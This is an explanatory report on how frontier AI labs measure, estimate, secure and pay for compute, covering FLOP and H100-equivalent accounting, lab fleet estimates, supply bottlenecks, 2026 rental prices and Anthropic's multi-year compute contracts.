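# How frontier AI labs plan, allocate and run short of compute

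## What is compute, and how is it measured?

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI models. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The heaviest users are the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. For most of the past few years, these labs have wanted more chips than they could get.

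Labs disclose little about their compute, so outsiders estimate it from electricity figures, cloud bills and chip sales, which all use different units. Converting between them requires assumptions that can easily change the estimate by a factor of two.

### What an AI chip does

A neural network is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To run the network, a computer repeatedly multiplies these parameters by other numbers and adds up the products. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. An AI chip devotes most of its circuitry to doing thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor is better at long chains of different instructions.

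The usual standard of comparison is the H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. According to Nvidia's datasheet, it has 80 gigabytes of memory, can read that memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, passes data to neighbouring chips at up to 900 gigabytes a second and draws up to 700 watts. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job with a different balance of speed, memory and cost.

One H100 is far too small for frontier work. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills the memory of 25 H100s before counting the working data that training adds. Even if the model fit on one chip, training it there would take thousands of years. Labs therefore split the job across many chips, each of which holds part of the model and processes a share of the data. The chips must combine their results at the end of each step before the next can start, so one slow chip or link delays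 all the others.

A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1, one of its data centres, to the others. It rented the facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

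### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve it. In a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter and the backward pass about 4. Hence the standard rule of thumb:

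FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives this rule in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models and applies it to a small language model. Training that model, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5e22 (7.5 × 10²²) FLOP.

Pretraining is a single enormous job that occupies a whole cluster at a steady load for weeks or months. Since no customer is waiting for an answer, the lab can put the cluster wherever there is enough power.

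Inference means running a trained model. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training, but its speed is often limited by how fast the chip can read memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. An H100 can do roughly 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte. Writing a token for a single user takes only about one operation per byte, which would leave the chip's arithmetic units idle nearly all the time. Providers therefore serve many users in one batch, so that each read of the parameters is shared among them.

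Inference also consists of many small, separate jobs. A few servers can answer a query, so a lab can spread the work over many sites. But demand for inference, unlike the load from a pretraining run, rises and falls with the working day. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes capacity problems at Anthropic that seemed worst when the European afternoon overlapped with the American morning. The company responded by counting use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits.

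Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, uses both inference and backward passes. The model uses inference to produce many attempts at a task. A grader scores them, and the lab then uses backward passes to adjust the model towards those that scored well. Attempts vary in length, so some chips finish early and have to wait, and the lab has to send every update to the chips that produce the next batch.

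The same H100 can do all of this work, though not equally well. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that inference on many large models runs best on Nvidia's newest systems, which link 72 chips in a rack, while the older H100 can still be the best value for training. Because the chips are largely interchangeable, the hours a lab uses to serve customers reduce the hours available to its researchers.

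### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it with a formula that the European Commission also sets out:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. Take 100,000 H100s with a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second each, 35% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds:

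100,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.35 × 7.78e6 ≈ 2.7e26 FLOP

By the rule of thumb for pretraining, that would be enough to train a model of one trillion parameters on 45 trillion tokens. Chip-hours are the usual unit in rental contracts and internal budgets. The run takes 216 million chip-hours (100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days), which is almost 25,000 years on one H100. At $2 a chip-hour, it costs about $430 million.

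An H100 has several peak speeds, so it is easy to use the wrong one. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is a trillion FLOP) for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. Both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern, and NVIDIA states in a footnote that the speeds are half as high without it. Ordinary 16-bit training does not use sparsity, so the right figure is about 989 teraFLOP per second, the 9.89e14 in the example. Using the largest number on the datasheet and ignoring utilisation would give 3.1e27 FLOP, more than eleven times the correct figure.

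The 35% utilisation is an assumption, and labs rarely publish their real figures. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples, which would raise the total here to 3.8e26. No run gets near 100%, because chips spend part of their time moving data and waiting for one another. A lab that rents chips by the hour pays the same price at any utilisation, so at 35% it pays in full for about a third of the chips' rated arithmetic.

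The $2 hourly rate is also a round number, and it was low by late 2026. SemiAnalysis' index of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the example run would cost between $590 million and $760 million. In late November, SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour for a large batch of H200s, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* from the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体. H200s have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. Prices depend heavily on contract length and cluster size, so a dollar figure for a training run is hard to interpret without the hourly rate used to calculate it.

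The measured compute of a training run also depends on which FLOP are counted. For the largest models, the Commission wants developers to count nearly everything that adds to the finished model's abilities. If a lab generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments do not count, nor do safety evaluations or the training of a separate model that serves as a grader. A model's official compute figure can therefore be much smaller than the total compute the lab used to develop it. The Commission also accepts an error of 30% either way, which is sensible given how uncertain the inputs are.

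### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Fleets contain many kinds of chip, and a simple count would treat a 2020 chip and a 2025 chip as equal. The usual solution is to convert each chip to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, without sparsity, by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP per second. By this measure, Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66 H100s, and Nvidia's GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, equals 2.53.

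The H100's advertised 16-bit speed with sparsity is also 1,979, and using that figure in the formula for an ordinary 16-bit run doubles the answer. In its work on chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI uses a different measure that multiplies speed by the number of bits in each number, which gives the H100 the same score at either precision. Both measures cover only theoretical peak arithmetic speed and ignore memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with the same rating may differ a good deal in how many customers they can serve.

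Data-centre companies, and increasingly the labs, describe compute in terms of electrical power instead. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, but its share of the server and network equipment brings the total to about 1,450 watts, based on Epoch AI's figures. The 100,000 chips in the example therefore need about 145 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses multiply that by 1.1 to 1.7, so the whole facility would draw 160 to 250 megawatts. Companies often announce a power figure without specifying whether it covers only the computing equipment or the whole facility.

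Each gigawatt also supports more computing power every year. A megawatt of H100s provides about 690 H100-equivalents, and a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a 9.5-fold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same two years.

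That estimate puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI supplied the power figure, but the range is still wide because Epoch AI had to guess the mix of chips and allow for rounding and for a small chance that the figure covered whole facilities. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million, which is about as close as outside estimates get to each other.

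Power figures for the future call for more caution, because a site can't be used for training until it has power and working chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* (2026) distinguishes between the capacity a lab has contracted, the capacity under construction, and the date the power comes on.

### Owning, renting and using

The company that uses a chip often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic runs models there. A ranking by ownership would count those chips under SpaceX, a ranking by use would count them under Anthropic, and adding the two rankings together would count them twice.

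A company can own far more computing power than its AI lab can use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. New chips take about six weeks to six months to install, so only around 70% of the total, or 3.4 million, were running. Google rents some of these to outside customers and uses some for advertising, search and other products. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably had the use of 1.6 million, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not publish the split.

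Even the compute a lab uses is hard to define exactly, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the chips serving Anthropic's models this way make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute, and includes them because Anthropic pays for them. The equivalent chips for OpenAI might add as much as a quarter to the lab's own fleet, but Epoch AI leaves them out. In both cases the lab may be unable to switch those chips to research, which matters more than how they are counted when estimating what a lab could train.

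Labs have to order all of this years before they know what they will need. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs, to arrive from 2027 through 2031, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, while its chip contracts came to about $800 billion, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate of spending the contracts would last some 45 years, so the company is counting on enormous growth. Needs also change from month to month. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. By the end of November sellers suddenly had excess supply, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, and Anthropic had decided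 not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, according to 钛媒体. A lab that orders too little has to limit its customers' use, turn new ones away or buy at short notice from whoever has chips left, while one that orders too much pays for idle machines or looks for someone to rent them. In December 2026 brokers were describing AI startups with too much compute, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

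## How much compute do frontier labs have, and what limits its growth?

OpenAI probably had more compute than any other frontier lab at the end of 2025, though Google DeepMind may have been ahead. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that published estimates in September 2026 for the five developers it believes have the most compute. The estimates cover all the chips a lab uses, including those that serve its customers. The table gives them in millions of H100-equivalents, with earlier figures from Epoch AI's methodology.

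| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A power figure from an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
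| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company filings and satellite images |

The methodology gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, and assumes a one-in-three chance that part of a second batch of chips at the Colossus 2 site was running by the end of the year.

### Where the estimates come from

Epoch AI produces the ranges by simulation. It assigns each uncertain input a distribution of plausible values, samples from all the distributions many times, and reports the median result with the 5th and 95th percentiles (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). Some of the distributions are guesses, so the ranges are only as reliable as Epoch AI's judgement of its own uncertainty.

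OpenAI has the firmest figure because it is the only lab to have disclosed its power capacity over time. Its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year, while its computing power roughly quadrupled.

For Anthropic, the power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI has an interest in making a rival look small, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9. It assumes that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which gives an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

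1,377 megawatts × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents

Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%. The total also fits with what is known of Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic and that held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It fits less well with cloud spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but by the memo's figures, it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch AI says Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip, but doesn't choose between these explanations.

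Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's running fleet at 46%, or 1.58 million of about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for corporate customers, with a range of 20% to 61%, and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half, with a range of 40% to 81%. The 46% is the average of these two guesses. The overall range is wide because both could easily be wrong in the same direction. SemiAnalysis thinks DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the cloud figure, because Gemini users outside the cloud business need chips too.

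Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of its own chips running at the end of 2025, but it too uses a large part of them outside its AI lab, to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Analysts put that part at 50% to 60% in mid-2025, in passing remarks on a podcast, before Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the lab gets about 52% of the chips, with a range of 33% to 81%, but calls its method "vibe-sy". It adds about 90,000 H100-equivalents for chips that Meta may have been renting from cloud companies.

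These figures are nearly a year old. Epoch AI has no formal estimates for 2026, but the evidence it has collected points to very fast growth. In testimony, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025. Its deal for Colossus 1 added about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Project Rainier grew by another 200,000 in the first half of the year. SpaceX had about 1.4 million by mid-2026, which left around 1.1 million for its own lab after Anthropic's share. Google was due to rent a further 280,000 from SpaceX starting in October.

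### The labs' share of world supply

By the end of 2025 chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were in use if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. The five medians in the table add up to 38% of the higher in-use estimate. Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15% to 20%. The remaining chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and AI for images, biology and robotics.

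So the labs still have room to grow, but they are using it up. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's more than quadrupled and Anthropic's, by the estimates in the table, rose nearly sixfold. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with two labs that have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. After *t* years it is:

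share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The labs' share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5. At that rate, it would pass 75% within five years and reach 100% after 5.6. Before then, either the labs' growth slows to the industry's pace or the industry's growth speeds up.

The date in this simple calculation depends heavily on how fast the world's stock grows. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these imply 2.2-fold annual growth in new computing power (1.7 × 1.3). If the world's stock grew at that rate and the two labs still quadrupled theirs each year, their share would rise from 20% to 100% in 2.7 years. But the labs may slow down first. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.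 If that means 12, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

A lack of money could end this rate of growth before any physical shortage does. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Once the labs use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the spending more than doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. The argument for a limit on the growth rate is convincing, but compute would still grow even if spending stayed flat, because companies would add chips every year and the new ones would be better than the old.

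### From chip factory to data centre

However much the labs can spend, the supply chain takes time to expand, and some parts of it take much longer than others.

The first step is making the processors, which the Taiwanese company TSMC does for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A silicon wafer spends several months in a TSMC factory, and a new factory takes years to build and equip, so TSMC cannot respond quickly to a jump in orders. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that capacity was tight on N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes. The finished processors then go to packaging, where TSMC or a contractor mounts them next to stacks of memory on a base with very fine wiring. Packaging was a bottleneck in the 2023 shortage, but a packaging line is quicker to add than a chip factory.

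Memory has been at least as scarce. The stacks beside the processor are high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which only three companies make in large volumes, and each generation of AI chip needs more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a GB200 has about 186 and its successor, the GB300, about 288, going by the rack specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Servers also need ordinary memory, and SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two standard kinds were heading for four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result, which kept AI chips off the rental market.

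Apart from chip factories, power has the longest lead times. By Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 GB200s with their servers need about 210 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs a high-voltage grid connection, a substation and large transformers, which can take years to get in crowded regions. Some developers generate power on site instead, but then they have to wait for gas turbines. According to SemiAnalysis, AI demand has pushed up the prices of products including turbines, fibre-optic cable and data-centre space. Third-party forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. To reach that, the two would together have to add about 7 to 9 gigawatts in one year, compared with the 1.3 gigawatts OpenAI added in 2025.

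Once a site has power, construction can go quickly. SpaceX's xAI had the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 running in September 2024 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, the second 100,000 by February 2025. At Colossus 2, the first 110,000 were running by October 2025 and the next 110,000 by April 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. New designs can still cause delays. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies had received the servers.

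It is hard to tell which of these steps limits growth most now. SemiAnalysis's evidence from the spring points to memory and advanced wafers. Epoch AI's methodology suggests using chip sales as a test. If a lack of power or buildings left chips sitting in storage, buyers would eventually order fewer, so healthy sales suggest that data centres have been keeping up. By that test, chips were the main limit through early 2026. But the test works only in hindsight, since buyers can stockpile chips for a while to keep their place in the queue. A single project may also face a different limit from the industry as a whole, such as a grid connection, because a lab can send its chips to another site but can't move the connection.

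The evidence had changed again by late November, when The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. Both are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of chips. The most likely explanation is that power and advanced chips still limit the very large sites labs want to open next, while smaller amounts of existing capacity have become easier to find.

### Is demand outgrowing capacity?

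The supply of compute could grow quickly and still fall behind demand. In a May 2026 study of inference, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce and compared the result with several measures of demand. The estimate assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which provide about 40% of the world's AI compute, ran one model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

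The chips first process the whole prompt at once and then write the answer one token at a time. For each stage, Epoch AI worked out how long the arithmetic takes and how long it takes to move data in and out of memory. Providers can overlap the two kinds of work, so the slower one sets the pace. For a rack of 72 GB200s that serves *B* users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the times in milliseconds are roughly:

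arithmetic: 1.5 × B

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B

The 869 is mostly the time spent reading the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters a thousand times, once for each token of the answer. This time is the same for one user as for hundreds, so larger batches raise the rack's output. At about 870 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and extra users only slow everyone's answers.

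In theory, a rack could produce a little over 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real test runs, and the model fit best with chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments lowered the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second. The test systems were much smaller than a full rack, so even the corrected estimate is an extrapolation.

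The estimated capacity of all the chips together is 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Longer prompts alone cut capacity by a factor of 40, which matters because coding agents often work with very long prompts. Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips.

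Its figure for growth in demand is about tenfold a year, but the evidence is much weaker. Google's count of the tokens it processes has grown at about that rate, and so has an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View. Both measures count tokens from small and large models together. Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second also seem to include prompts. If there were eight prompt tokens for every answer token, only about 130 million tokens a second would be answers.

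A more basic problem is that these figures count tokens that companies actually served. If the world served ten times as many tokens in a year while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, the remaining factor of three must have come from smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle. Epoch AI concedes that efficiency gains may explain much of the growth. The gap between the two growth rates therefore overstates any shortage.

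Epoch AI also estimated demand from software engineers' token use. Some engineers at Apple reportedly may use up to $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, 47% use AI daily. If they all used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The world's newest chips could supply that with short prompts but would struggle with the longest ones. The calculation assumes that usage at two very rich companies is typical.

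The study makes a stronger case for a shortage of compute for long prompts than for a general shortage. It estimated that there was ample capacity for worldwide use at the time at short and medium prompt lengths, but it assumed that all of the newest chips were used to serve customers rather than for research.

### Rental prices in 2026

Chip rents rose for most of 2026, as would be expected if chips were becoming scarcer. One-year contract prices for H100s rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Before late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most of the market had expected H100 rents to fall as the newer Blackwell chips arrived.

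The rise continued into the autumn. On 7 September the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The H200 was at $4.56 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $6.75. Price levels differed between indexes. EconoTimes reported $2.74 for completed H100 rentals in mid-October, up 4.6% from a month before, which implies only about $2.62 in mid-September. Prices were volatile, but the indexes probably also covered different kinds of deal.

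Rents then fell. By late November, the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, rented for $10.87 an hour on Ornn's index, down 24% from its mid-October peak. The H200 was down 16% and the B200 8.8% from their peaks in early November. These figures come from a Cailian Press report reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026) in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. At $6.53 and $9.07 an hour, the H200 and B200 still cost 43% and 34% more than in early September.

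According to the same report, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had also cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. That is close to what its largest customers pay. Google's deal for 110,000 chips at $920 million a month comes to about $11.50 per chip per hour. Small customers had been paying a premium because they couldn't find chips elsewhere, and that premium has largely gone. SpaceX also had reason to cut early because it rents mostly on short contracts and expects a large number of new chips in 2027. Its asking price for the H200s that Anthropic is giving up, for delivery in early 2027, was 23% below the current market rate.

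Elon Musk disputed that there was a general decline in GPU rental prices. He wrote on 28 November that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk is selling the clusters he says are getting more expensive, but the distinction is plausible because a lab can't assemble a large training cluster by renting a few thousand chips in each of twenty places. Labs also get most of their rented capacity through four- or five-year contracts, at prices the public indexes barely cover, so cheaper small rentals are weak evidence that labs have enough compute.

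## How do labs secure compute years before they need it?

Frontier labs sign most of their compute contracts years in advance, often for data centres that haven't been built yet. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because it had to describe them to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. They appear in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October and amended on 2 and 10 November.

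Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents per dollar of its $16.3 billion in revenue, down from about two dollars a year earlier. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of the capacity it had ordered in advance. Anthropic would still owe the same amount for that capacity if its revenue fell.

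### Rent, lease or own

Labs usually sign a contract of seven to ten years with a cloud company, which buys the chips, installs them and keeps them running. The lab needs little capital of its own. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. In return, the lab promises a minimum payment and accepts the cloud company's building schedule. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

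Renting at short notice is quicker, because the chips are already running, but it costs more. In the third quarter of 2026, short-term commitments made up $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill. The company told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations were the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

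A lab can also lease chips and pay another company to house them. In Anthropic's version, which it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and provide and manage the building, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years before interest, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, by Tully's figures, so Anthropic takes on much more of the financial risk than under a cloud contract. In exchange, it expects to save money in the long term and depend less on companies that build competing models.

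Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal to finance chips for Anthropic, which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026, though nobody had confirmed that it had closed. A company created for the purpose would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent would repay the lenders. The lenders mainly worry that the chips will lose their value before the rent has covered the loan. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, would bear part of that risk on the safer portions of the debt.

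Google designs its own chips and owns its data centres, so it can move surplus compute to its other products, which a lab without other products can't do. But building at that scale takes years of heavy capital spending. Google still runs short and rents chips from SpaceX on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI has begun to follow Google's approach. By early December it was in talks to put its own "Jalapeño" chips in a data centre belonging to SB Energy, The Information reported.

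### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic uses nearly all of these routes at once. The table lists its main supply contracts as of November 2026, with terms from Sean and Zinner.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon, cloud | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
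| Microsoft, cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, starting in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, extra TPUs | An estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, prices and deployment |

The difference between "at least" and "up to" matters because Anthropic has to pay the shortfall if it spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon. Spread evenly over their terms, the three cloud minimums come to about $34 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic would spend on all its compute in a year at its third-quarter rate.

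The $120.5 billion SpaceX figure is a maximum, and most of it is optional. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the chips in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements at the first opportunity, one would end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. It would pay less than $19 billion from December through May (six months at $3.1 billion).

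### Reconciling the totals

Press accounts of Anthropic's total commitments ranged from $518 billion to about $800 billion. The October prospectus left the total blank, so reporters had to add up the contracts, and they included different ones.

*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report published by KSL, gives the lowest figure, which comes from an earlier confidential draft. The figure matches the sum of six entries: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and about $20 billion for the chip company AMD. Some of these amounts changed before the public filing.

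Forlini's total of $542–567 billion consists of $417 billion in contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and the $125–150 billion for extra TPUs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds chip leases to $475 billion of cloud purchases and gets as much as $750 billion. Some of the contracts in Forlini's $417 billion last 20 years, much longer than any cloud contract in the table, so the $417 billion is probably mostly leases, which would make it separate from Kahn's $475 billion. The two add up to $892 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Downing both give about $800 billion, which would fit the same leases plus purchases from only the four largest cloud suppliers.

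On 2 November, Anthropic filled in the blank with a total of $895.4 billion, close to that sum. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is the best total to use, though Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the extra TPUs, which would probably bring the total to between $1.03 and $1.05 trillion. Of the earlier $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves about $680 billion that Anthropic has to pay more or less regardless of what happens.

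The payments stretch over almost two decades. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which is enough to cover the first year without new money, but it will need much more revenue to cover the whole decade.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine because it hasn't gone public. Reuters compares Anthropic's draft total with Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan. The comparison is loose, since Stargate is a building plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, while Anthropic's total consists of its own contracts. Annual spending is easier to compare. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months. Anthropic's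 commitments for the following 12 months already exceed OpenAI's 2026 figure.

Google is the supplier in many of these contracts. If its own models need less compute than it planned for, Anthropic's minimum payments still cover part of the cost of its data centres. But Google takes on the risk that Anthropic becomes unable to pay. Amazon faces the same risk, with Anthropic accounting for about 19% of its cloud division's contracted backlog, by Sean's calculation.

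### Suppliers with other interests

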